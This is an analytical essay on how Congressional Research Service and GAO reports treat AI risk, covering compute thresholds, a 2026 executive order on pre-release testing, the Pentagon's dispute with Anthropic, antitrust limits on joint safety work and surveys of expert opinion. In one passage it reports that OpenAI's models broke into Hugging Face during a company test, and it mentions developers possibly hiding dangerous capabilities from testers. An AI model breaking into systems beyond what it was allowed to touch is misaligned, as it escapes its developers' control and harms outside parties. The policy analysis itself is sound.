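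Congress could instead regulate how companies in every industry use automated systems. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which did not pass, would have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require large companies to assess how the systems that make or support important decisions affect consumers. One advantage is that lawmakers would not have to settle which software counts as AI. Critics object that this would leave out smaller companies, which also sell these systems, including to state and local governments. Harris suggests covering every company and giving the smaller ones money or technical help.

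The third approach regulates AI within particular sectors, such as finance, elections or health care. Harris lists bills for each sector but gives no arguments for or against this approach, unlike the other two. In its favor, bank regulators already know how banks work, and a House task force endorsed regulation by sector in December 2024. But a general-purpose model that could help someone make a virus doesn't belong to any sector until someone uses it, and by then a rule for hospitals or banks is of little help. The cross-sector bill has a similar gap because it covers decisions about consumers, and a chatbot that gives a stranger dangerous instructions isn't making such a decision.

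The first option Harris describes is to leave the law as it is. That would avoid new burdens on American companies competing with China, but states would continue to pass their own laws, and critics say the resulting patchwork is especially costly for small firms. Existing law can apply to some uses of AI. Harris gives the example of the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which agreed to stop using facial recognition for five years after the FTC accused it of using the technology unfairly on customers. But the FTC acted after the alleged harm, and while that approach is reasonable for policing shops, it is poorly suited to preventing a pandemic.

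Harris also suggests that Congress could order agencies to write a joint policy on AI safety that spells out each one's responsibilities, based on a framework that has coordinated federal oversight of biotechnology since 1986. This is one of the report's more useful ideas for anyone worried about catastrophic risk, because a single AI model could create problems for several agencies at once. However, a joint policy would not give any agency new powers.

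### Where to draw the line on computing power

Biden's order shows how a rule for the technology itself can work. It used the amount of computation that goes into training to identify which models were powerful enough to matter, and developers had to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth as high. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce the models' risks and report serious incidents, as well as provide information, which was all that Biden's order required.

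No model in use had reportedly reached the American threshold of 10^26 when Biden signed the order in October 2023. By May 2025, according to an analysis that Harris cites, numerous models had passed 10^25 but only xAI's Grok-3 had passed 10^26. The choice between the two thresholds therefore greatly affected how many models a rule covered.

One advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. The threshold also spares most small companies, because training a model large enough to reach it is expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI* (2026) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $390 million to train, excluding data and staff.

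The main disadvantage is that the computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The same paper reports a claim by the Chinese company DeepSeek to have trained one of its language models in 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 10^10 chip-seconds. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for such hardware, the total was about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is less than half the European threshold and about a twenty-fifth of the American one. Yet Harris mentions DeepSeek as one of the innovative startups that help China compete.

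Harris's general warning about rigid rules applies especially to a threshold that Congress writes into a statute. Congress could let an agency revise the threshold as training methods improve, and 10^26 was only the order's initial threshold. The order also set a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Harris leaves this lower threshold out of the body of the report, although it covered models that could be relevant to biological weapons.

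### Voluntary access before release

President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, relies on capability instead. Agencies are to use classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Capability is closer to what legislators care about than a count of operations, but because the tests are classified, a company can't apply them to its own plans and Congress can't publicly debate whether the threshold is in the right place.

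The order asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a covered model. In the Congressional Research Service (CRS) explainer, Jaikaran and colleagues write that this period comes before the company releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. MeriTalk describes it as up to 30 days before public release. The difference matters if partners get a model weeks before the public, because under CRS's description the government would see it before either group.

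Jaikaran and colleagues say the main benefit of early access is that agencies might find a model's weaknesses, or ways to abuse it, sooner. They warn that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Nonparticipation is probably the most serious gap, because a company that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to decline. Earlier agreements that gave NIST access to new models had a similar weakness, since they covered only OpenAI and Anthropic.

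A company that takes part may face probing questions about its model's design, training data and red-teaming results, and it might worry about what the government will do with the answers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone until the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

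Jaikaran and colleagues suggest that Congress consider how actions like this one affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer might hide a dangerous capability to avoid restrictions, or might cooperate because it knows the government can restrict its models anyway. In either case, federal policy is not entirely voluntary.

The explainer's most important question is whether Congress should keep the voluntary approach or require testing of certain models before release. CRS gives no arguments for either option and doesn't ask what should happen when a model fails a test. The order does not require licensing or government clearance, so if agencies found that a model could disable a power grid, the order itself would not let them block its release. A law that required testing without specifying what happens after a failure would have the same problem.

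Testing before release also can't prevent harm that occurs earlier. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during one of the company's own tests. A law would have to regulate how developers run powerful models internally to cover such a case, and neither Harris's report nor the explainer lists that option.

Jaikaran and colleagues at CRS cite the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as an example of a bill that would require evaluation before deployment. That bill is mainly about discrimination by algorithms, in areas such as hiring and housing, and contains little about cyberattacks or loss of control. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) introduced in September 2025, would have been a closer match. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing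 program before deployment and would fine those that refused.

### The disputes with Anthropic

CRS's papers on the government's disputes with Anthropic cover a different kind of oversight, in which the government is the customer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and said today's frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts.

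In the Congressional Research Service Insight on the dispute, Kelley Sayler says Congress could write the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law, require the Pentagon to notify Congress about its use of such weapons or of AI models, or restrict funds for uses it considers too risky. Writing the directive into law would stop the Pentagon from changing it on its own. At present, the Secretary of Defense only has to tell the defense committees about a change within 30 days and explain it.

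If Congress made the directive law, a weapon could still choose its own targets, which would not satisfy everyone who wants human control of weapons. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would give a human commander final authority over any use of force by an autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapon, according to MeriTalk. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to authorize a nuclear launch or to carry out a lethal drone strike without explicit human approval. The limit on funds is the only one of Sayler's options that could go as far as these bills.

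The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), an In Focus published in May, covers the effects on innovation and competition. Its options for Congress are to examine the Pentagon's authority to make the designation, legislate on sensitive uses of AI such as public surveillance, or wait for the courts. One of its closing questions, which CRS doesn't try to answer, is how punishing a company for keeping its safety measures might affect other companies' work on safety. That effect may be the most important consequence for AI risk, since seeing a developer lose government business over a safety limit gives its rivals a reason not to set one.

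If Congress waits for the courts, a ruling could make a law unnecessary or show where one is needed. But the courts are deciding whether the government acted legally, and a ruling on procurement law will not settle whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon. The wait could also be long, since MeriTalk reports that the two courts have reached different results and that the dispute could go to the Supreme Court.

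CRS's papers give different accounts of where the cases stand. In the Insight, Sayler writes that an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's motion in April, "thus undoing the lower court's injunction". The In Focus describes two separate lawsuits. In one, a judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's directive. In the other, the appeals court refused to stop the Pentagon from labeling Anthropic a risk. The second account is more plausible, since denying a company's request in one lawsuit doesn't cancel an order it won in another. A member who read only the Insight could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had lost all its protection, and so weigh waiting against legislating quite differently.

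### Antitrust law and joint safety work

Competing developers could provide some oversight themselves by warning each other about dangers, testing models together or agreeing to slow down, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. CRS Legal Sidebar LSB11485 covers how that law applies to collaboration on AI safety. CRS's longer-running In Focus on AI and competition is about whether a few large companies could shut out rivals, and doesn't cover safety collaboration. Its options include more money for antitrust enforcement, changes to the law, and no legislation.

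Whether antitrust law is an obstacle depends on what the companies want to do. It is less likely to prevent them from sharing technical information about a threat. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for AI, but notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

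An agreement to pause is legally riskier. According to Lawfare, if a court saw a coordinated pause as a limit on output, the pause would be illegal per se, meaning the court would not weigh its benefits. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers are told, so that they can stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk of such a scheme depends on how firmly the companies commit to it, according to Lawfare.

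Officials from both parties doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. An article in Just Security argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason developers don't work together on these risks, although it concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also be obstacles. Both sides could be right, because a company's lawyers may advise against collaboration that a court would allow.

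Senators Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July to establish how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Schiff's office, in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), says that current law protects sharing information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI. Its main example is Chinese laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, to copy their abilities cheaply. This is a good reason to let companies share information, but it is less relevant to a pause, and companies have a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their products.

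Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Congress would do well to treat information sharing and a joint slowdown as separate proposals, because the first may need little more than clearer guidance from regulators, while the second may need a change in the law.

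### GAO's options and recommendations

GAO's policy options for AI companies are milder than most of CRS's. In its April 2025 assessment of generative AI, GAO included keeping the status quo as an option. To address risks to people, it also suggested that policymakers encourage the use of existing frameworks, such as its own 2021 guide and NIST's, and expand efforts to share best practices and set standards. These steps could help a company that wants to be careful but would do little about one that doesn't, because a developer can ignore a framework without legal penalty.

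Listing the status quo is still useful because it reminds legislators that doing nothing is a choice with consequences, and it gives them a baseline for comparing the other options. But the comparison only works if GAO can say how well the status quo is working, and GAO said in the same assessment that it could not make definitive statements about the risks.

GAO is much firmer with federal agencies. Its 35 recommendations of December 2023 were meant to get agencies to fully carry out federal requirements on AI, including the basic step of keeping an inventory of how they use it, since nobody can oversee a system they don't know about. Harris reports that 31 of the 35 were still open in May 2025, so agencies had dealt with only four, or about 11 percent, in 17 months. This slow start suggests that formal recommendations do not quickly change how the government handles AI. GAO's cybersecurity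 recommendations have an 84 percent completion rate, but that rate covers 15 years, so the two are not fairly comparable.

One of GAO's recommendations came closer to addressing catastrophic risk. Biden's 2023 order had required the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as energy and water systems, to assess how AI could endanger it. GAO reviewed the first round of assessments in December 2024 and found that none fully measured the level of risk, which requires estimating both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Without those estimates, agencies could not properly match their precautions to the risks. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security quickly update the guidance and template it gave the agencies, and the department agreed.

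GAO was asking for a way to tell large risks from small ones, which its own papers on AI and CRS's mostly lack. A month later, Trump revoked the order that had required the assessments. GAO can keep urging a department to improve its guidance, but it can't keep a requirement in force after a president has removed it. Congress could require the assessments by law and ask GAO to check them.

Harris also suggests that GAO study whether agencies have enough legal authority to deal with AI. The White House budget office had asked agencies for their plans, including any legal powers they could use, but few appear to have published complete answers. For a committee drafting a law, such a study might be more useful than a covert test of chatbots, because it could show which dangers no agency has the power to address.

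### Proposals the papers leave out

Members of Congress and others have proposed several stronger measures. The table compares how CRS treated eight options in Harris's 2025 report and in the 2026 explainer on Trump's order.

| Option | Report on regulation, 2025 | Explainer on the order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current approach | Arguments for and against | Raised as a question |
| Require testing before release | Described in California and EU examples | Raised as a question |
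| License developers | One proposal and one objection | Notes that the order stops short of it |
| Block a model that fails a test | Only as part of licensing | No |
| Protect joint safety work from antitrust law | No | No |
| Override state AI laws | Reports complaints about a patchwork | No |
| Pause development | No | No |
| Ban superintelligence | No | No |

Licensing is the strongest option that Harris discusses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and take the license away from companies that broke safety standards. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed their own licensing system that September. Harris also reports the objection that Altman's idea could keep startups and open-source developers out of the market. The objection is serious, especially when a market leader makes the proposal.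 But Harris doesn't discuss what a developer would have to show to get a license, or whether a high threshold would exempt the startups.

The omission of the override of state laws is surprising, because the House had voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws about two weeks before Harris's report came out. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI (2026)*, the public radio station WYSO reports that one of the main questions in any legislation will be whether federal rules should replace state ones. A weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws could leave the public less protected from catastrophic risk than no federal law at all.

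A pause had also become a mainstream subject by September 2026. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for immediate action in line with what leading AI figures were saying about slowing down. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, rejected a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose its lead over China, and said that companies could slow down voluntarily. But a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its rivals, and companies that agreed to slow down together could run into the antitrust problem. A CRS paper covering both a pause and antitrust law could have explained why Johnson's position is harder to put into practice than it sounds.

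CRS could analyze a pause without supporting one. It would need to explain which training runs a pause would cover, how inspectors could detect a violation, what would end the pause, and what China might do in the meantime. Some of those questions have no good answers yet, and a legislator should know that before voting for a pause or dismissing one.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. To write such a ban, legislators would have to define a system that nobody has built and find a test for when a developer was close to building one. Neither of the two measures that Harris and Jaikaran and colleagues describe, computing power and a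 set of cyber tests, would be enough for that.

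## Why are the reports cautious, and how late do they arrive?

CRS's rules let an analyst write about a pause in AI development or a ban on superintelligence, as long as the paper doesn't recommend one. But a draft has to satisfy several people before Congress sees it, and any of them may worry about how members will react. GAO's rules require evidence, which is hard to get for a future danger. These procedures explain much of the caution in both agencies' papers on AI. They explain less of the delay, since nearly half of the longest wait for a GAO report on generative AI passed before the auditors started work.

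### How CRS reviews a draft

At the Congressional Research Service (CRS), an analyst's peers, supervisors and division managers all review a draft. The CRS Editorial and Review Office also checks more than 30 kinds of products and presentations before release. Its standards include objectivity, nonpartisanship, accuracy and "currency" (being up to date). These standards can conflict on a subject like AI, because each additional review makes the paper a little less current.

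CRS analysts often deal with disputed claims by attributing them to supporters and opponents. In the 2025 report on regulation, Laurie Harris wrote that supporters of new rules feared dangerous AI systems and opponents feared losing ground to China. Readers learn from this that a claim is contested, and CRS avoids appearing to take a side. But readers don't learn which side has better evidence, which is often what a legislator most needs from an expert.

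The president of CRS's staff union told a House committee in 2019 that reviewers sometimes ordered analysts to be cautious. Reviewers stopped some analysts from bringing together new perspectives and told them to "focus only on what others have said", according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an article in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress. The union president also said that analysts had begun to censor themselves, scaling back ambitious papers before any reviewer saw them. The union has its own disputes with management, so its account is not neutral, but it fits the way CRS has written about the most serious AI risks. The rule can't be absolute, though, because Harris wrote for CRS that the alignment problem was unsolved, without attributing the claim to anyone else.

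### The argument over neutrality

The 1970 law that created the modern CRS gave it a bolder role than its papers on AI suggest. It authorized CRS to hire specialists who could determine whether enacting a proposal was advisable, estimate its results and describe alternatives. In a 2004 memorandum, CRS's managers required staff to adopt "neutrality" when they spoke in public. Staff complained that this meant they should "take no positions and reach no conclusions".

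Louis Fisher, a CRS specialist on the separation of powers, argued that neutrality kept analysts from stating what their own research had found. In 2006 he gave a journalist an accurate description of his report on the weak legal protections for whistleblowers, and a committee chair objected. According to First Branch Forecast, the director apparently told him to apologize to his division manager or lose his job. He ended up doing similar work elsewhere in the Library of Congress.

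Kevin Kosar, who worked at CRS from 2003 to 2014, wrote in 2015 that it had become "remarkably risk-averse". He has said that for a time its managers told analysts not to call the last section of a report "conclusion". He partly blamed the internet. In a blog post that E&E News quoted, he wrote that reports a few staffers used to read on paper began to appear in national newspapers, and that legislators and bloggers attacked the people who had written them.

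In January 2018, a group of current and former analysts wrote to CRS's director and the Librarian of Congress. They said that CRS had become a "neutral compiler of facts and opinions" on some controversial subjects and offered little assessment of which were credible. They also said that CRS seemed to have avoided a few topics almost entirely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Does CRS Need to “Recalibrate Its Objectivity”?* (2018) quotes their letter.

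One of the signers, the legislative attorney Alexandra Wyatt, used climate change as an example. She thought her colleagues did a "good job" of dismissing claims that humans were not the main cause of global warming, but were too timid about how large the danger was. CRS's front office had condemned her conduct in a memo after she departed from an approved script at a seminar to describe the scientific consensus and its opponents. CRS's papers on AI have a similar weakness, since they name many dangers but rarely indicate how large any of them is. But experts disagree much more about advanced AI than about climate change, so a cautious AI analyst may be describing the evidence correctly.

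CRS's defenders can point to the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995 even though its work was generally of high quality, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service* notes. CRS and GAO each lost more than a fifth of their staff in the same period. An agency that both parties fund has to keep the trust of both, and a Republican who thinks CRS is working for the Democrats will stop reading its papers, however good they are. Steven Aftergood, who then ran the Federation's project on government secrecy, called this a "conundrum", because analysts invite attacks if they give their judgment and waste their expertise if they withhold it.

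CRS's own account of its rules weakens the case for withholding judgment. Wyatt said the only response she received to the letter was a copy of the existing objectivity policy. But CRS spokesman Stephen Dagadakis told E&E News by email that CRS makes expert judgments about what a policy would probably do, though it does not advocate. Under that rule, an analyst could write, without recommending anything, that a fixed threshold of computing power will probably miss some dangerous models, or that a voluntary testing program will probably miss the companies with the most to hide.

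The rule also can't explain some of the gaps in the papers on AI. Todd Kuiken's 2026 In Focus on biosecurity left out the randomized laboratory trial that found no clear benefit to novices from using AI. Reporting that result isn't partisan, so a lack of space or time is a more likely reason than neutrality. Most of the critics' examples also date from before Karen Donfried became CRS's director in 2024, and none involves AI.

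### The withdrawn tax report and later pressure

CRS withdrew a report on tax policy by the economist Thomas Hungerford in 2012, after senators objected to his conclusions. It later reissued the report with some of the language softened but the conclusions intact, according to First Branch Forecast. The case shows that pressure from members can get a report withdrawn for a while and may lead CRS to soften its wording, even if the findings don't change.

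CRS's firing of Morris Davis, a former military prosecutor, in 2009 is weaker evidence about the reports. Davis had criticized the Obama administration's detainee policy in the *Wall Street Journal*, giving his personal views. An agency can reasonably restrict what its staff publish under their own names and still let them write frankly for Congress.

More recent pressure has come through budgets and appointments. House appropriators tried to cut GAO's funding by nearly half in 2025 and by about a quarter in 2026. President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, in May 2025, and Robert Newlen has been acting Librarian since. The Librarian appoints CRS's director, so a new Librarian could change CRS's leadership. GAO also has an acting head.

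There is no public evidence that any of this changed a paper on AI. GAO released its covert test of chatbots six months after House appropriators approved the 2026 cut, and the test embarrassed four of the country's most prominent AI companies. Self-censorship would be much harder to detect, because there is no record of a paper that an analyst decides not to propose.

### What GAO requires as evidence

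GAO's caution comes more from its standards of proof. Its technology assessments follow an internal quality framework that calls for "sufficient and appropriate evidence", and its audits follow published government standards with a similar requirement. Auditors can easily meet that requirement when counting the AI systems a department runs. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. It checked the agencies' lists for duplicates and missing entries, found both, and judged the data good enough for a general overview.

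GAO can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, so the evidence about them consists of laboratory tests, expert judgment and arguments about systems that don't exist yet. Auditing standards give little guidance on how much of that evidence is "sufficient", so GAO usually writes that something "may" or "could" happen. That wording is safe, but it doesn't distinguish a remote possibility from a likely one.

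GAO also sends out its drafts for comment, to recipients that vary with the subject. It sent a draft of the October 2024 report on how companies develop generative AI to selected outside experts and incorporated their technical comments. It sent a draft of the July 2025 report to 14 federal bodies. Three sent technical comments, ten had none, and the White House budget office did not respond. The comments probably corrected some errors, but there is no sign that GAO softened its findings in response.

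### Twenty-five months from letter to last report

On 22 June 2023, Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters asked GAO for a detailed assessment of the harms of generative AI (Markey, 2023). They called the need urgent and listed 13 questions. The last was how more capable AI might hurt or kill people, "up to human extinction", and what could be done to prevent this. The senators also cited a poll in which more than a third of surveyed researchers said AI could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe".

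By the end of June, GAO had agreed to assess generative AI and said that staff with the right skills would be available shortly, according to FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*. It had not yet determined how long the work would take. It eventually produced four reports.

| GAO report | Released | Months after the letter | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
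| Technologies and commercial applications | 20 June 2024 | 12 | How the models work |
| Training, development and deployment | 22 October 2024 | 16 | Testing, training data and attacks on models |
| Environmental and human effects | 22 April 2025 | 22 | Energy, water and risks to people |
| Use at federal agencies | 29 July 2025 | 25 | How agencies use and manage generative AI |

GAO addressed the first, second and fourth reports to Peters and Markey, and the fourth lists the other three as part of the same body of work. In *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Markey's office (2025) linked the third report to the letter, which Markey said he and Peters had written "nearly two years ago".

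The senators waited longest for an answer to their gravest question, and the answer had little substance. The word "extinction" does not appear in the first two reports or in the summary of GAO's *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), although that report covered risks to people. The senators had also asked whether commercial pressure cuts into the time for testing models before release and how developers keep attackers from stealing them, both of which matter for catastrophic risk. The October 2024 report on developers' practices was the natural place to answer both questions, but GAO addressed neither there. The senators had offered in their letter to adjust the study's scope, so their staff may have agreed to leave some questions out.

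The fourth report took 25 months from the request letter, but GAO worked on it only for the last 13, from June 2024 to July 2025. Agencies get at most 30 days of that time to comment on a draft. GAO had split the request into four studies and did not start them all at once. It credits four of the same people in the second and fourth reports, which suggests that several of the studies needed the same specialists.

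GAO can work faster. It wrote the second report in about four months, although it drew on interviews from the earlier work. Its assessment of AI and cybersecurity seems to have taken about six months, since the project began in May 2026 and GAO released a report on the subject that November. GAO had also published a two-page Spotlight on generative AI nine days before Markey and Peters sent their letter, which cites the Spotlight.

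### How far the models moved in the meantime

The first report shows how quickly the subject changed. GAO listed 25 models from seven companies as of April 2024, and 23 of them had come out in the ten months since the senators wrote. The two older models were Google's PaLM 2 and Microsoft's Florence. Some of the 23 were new versions of older products, so the count shows how quickly the models on the market changed, but not how much more they could do.

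The computing power used in training allows a rough comparison of models over the whole period. Four months after the letter, reportedly no model in use had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's order, but Grok-3 had passed it by May 2025, a month after GAO's third report. This measure doesn't show whether Grok-3 was better at planning an attack than the chatbots of 2023.

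Delay harms some findings more than others. A statement about what the best model can do may be wrong within months, which is why all four companies could answer GAO's covert test by saying that their products had improved. A finding that developers keep their training data secret, or that users can prompt a model to break its safety rules, stays true much longer. GAO's October 2024 report consists mostly of findings like these, so its age matters less. The July 2025 report went out of date faster because its newest figures described 2024 and federal use had grown almost ninefold in a year.

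CRS usually publishes faster than GAO. Its paper on AI agents and cyberattacks came out four months after Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign, and its explainer on Trump's June 2026 order appeared the following month. CRS can move quickly because its short papers use published sources and need no interviews or agency comments. It can also revise a paper under the same number, which GAO generally doesn't do with a finished assessment. But CRS relies on other people's evidence, so it has little to report when nobody has studied a question.

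### CRS's own trial of AI

Donfried, CRS's director, gave more details of the agency's trial of machine-written bill summaries at a Committee on House Administration hearing on 25 June 2026, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026). CRS had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and fewer than 3 percent of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year, a little over 1 percent of CRS's budget, for more specialized and confidential models and for five data scientists and AI developers.

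Fewer than 90 of the 3,000 summaries passed. Six models summarizing every bill would have produced about 6,000 summaries, so most of the bills probably didn't go to every model. The trial also pooled results from two years in which the models improved a great deal, so a single pass rate could hide a recent model that did much better than the rest. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many first drafts by people would pass the same review unchanged.

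Lawmakers were "stunned" by the result, FedScoop reported. Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, said policymakers should not have "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. That is a fair warning about a chatbot's summary of a bill, but a member could wrongly conclude from it that inaccurate models pose little danger. A model that writes poor bill summaries may still be good at finding flaws in software.

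CRS needs help summarizing bills. It has 12 people for the job, and members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress by April 2026, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*. That is nearly 1,200 bills per person. Newlen asked the Senate for $5.4 million for a secure AI platform for the whole Library, because its staff can't put confidential data into their current tools. Donfried said CRS planned to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027.

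Congressional offices are already using AI tools instead of waiting for reports. Representative Keith Self's team built one that summarizes bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts regulatory impact statements, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna had to explain why a summary of one of her amendments included the words "Claude responded". A staffer who gets an instant answer from a chatbot may never see the slower CRS paper, and no review office will have checked the chatbot's answer. Donfried told members that she was not confident that AI models produce accurate analysis and would prefer that members come to CRS, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*.

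Automating bill summaries would do little to speed up papers on AI risk, because different people write those papers. Outside critics want a larger change. Before the hearing, the American Governance Institute (2026) urged the committee to press CRS for timelier analysis and tools designed around what staff need. First Branch Forecast argued that producing the same reports faster would disappoint, because CRS doesn't know whether its reports are useful to the people who request them.

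### Staff, and a new technology office

CRS has about 400 analysts and attorneys, according to Legis1. In fiscal 2024 it answered 75,000 requests from congressional offices, or nearly 190 for each analyst and attorney if they handled them all. It also published about 1,000 new reports and updated 1,700. Kosar complained that Congress uses CRS as "a kind of help desk", which leaves less time for deep research. The shortage is easy to see on AI, where Harris wrote all three of CRS's general introductions. One analyst can't follow every new model and also write long studies of what they might do in five years.

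GAO has more people for long studies than CRS does. GAO says its science team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025, and gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. A consultation can reach a member's office long before a report does, and specialists may speak more freely in it. Outsiders can't check whether they do, and the same is true of CRS's confidential memoranda.

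Some members have wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so reopening it would mainly take an appropriation. House appropriators included $6 million for it in their fiscal 2020 bill, but the final law left the money out. A 2019 study that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration instead recommended strengthening CRS and GAO and giving staffers a single place to go for help with science and technology.

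By then GAO had already taken over "a form of reporting pioneered by" the old office (GAO, 2025). A revived office would not necessarily be faster, since the original's studies often took more than a year. It also would not be safer from political pressure, because Congress could stop funding it again. Its main advantage would be a permanent staff, free of audits and constituents' questions, who could keep one assessment of frontier models up to date instead of starting a new one for each request.

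## Do the reports give a fair picture of expert opinion?

CRS and GAO usually describe expert opinion on AI risk accurately but incompletely. They tell Congress that some people fear dangerous AI and others worry more about regulation, but they rarely say how many hold each view. This omission matters because about half of the AI researchers who answered the latest large survey put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10 percent or more.

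A fair account of expert opinion tells the reader which positions exist, who holds them, how common they are and what evidence they rest on. "Critics doubt that the bridge is safe" may be true, but it gives only a position. "Nine of the twelve engineers who inspected the bridge found cracks in its supports" also gives the people, the proportion and the evidence, and a legislator would probably respond to it much faster. A paper can therefore be accurate throughout and still not give a fair account of expert opinion.

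### Three passages

Laurie Harris's June 2025 Congressional Research Service report on AI regulation attributes the fear of dangerous AI to "proponents" of new rules and the arguments against new rules to "opponents". Harris gives footnotes for the opponents' arguments but none for the sentence about danger. The labels also group people by the policy they want, so someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who only wants clearer liability rules are both proponents.

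The second passage comes from the Congressional Research Service's July 2026 explainer on President Trump's executive order. Chris Jaikaran and colleagues write that a "central tension" in American debates about AI has been how to support innovation and competitiveness while minimizing safety and security risks. They don't say who is on either side or how large anyone thinks the risks are.

The third is GAO's statement in its 2018 forum report that "some observers" thought general AI was unlikely for decades.

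| Passage | Positions | Who holds them | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS on regulation, 2025 | For and against new rules | "Proponents" and "opponents" | Not given |
| CRS on the executive order, 2026 | Two goals of policy | Nobody named | Not given |
| GAO on general AI, 2018 | General AI is unlikely for decades | "Some observers" | Not given |

GAO's phrase made a common view look like a minority one. In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical researcher gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That is a demanding standard, but the answer suggests that most researchers would have agreed with GAO's observers. The survey was widely discussed in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so GAO could have cited it. Stating the proportion of researchers who agreed would have made the report more reassuring here,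 which is some evidence that the agencies are vague out of habit rather than to play down the danger.

### What AI Impacts' surveys found

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. A different team asked a similar question in 2019 and got a median of 2 percent, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

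The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One version of a question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Disempowerment means that people survive but lose control of their future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who answered this version. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the survey, reported that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording.

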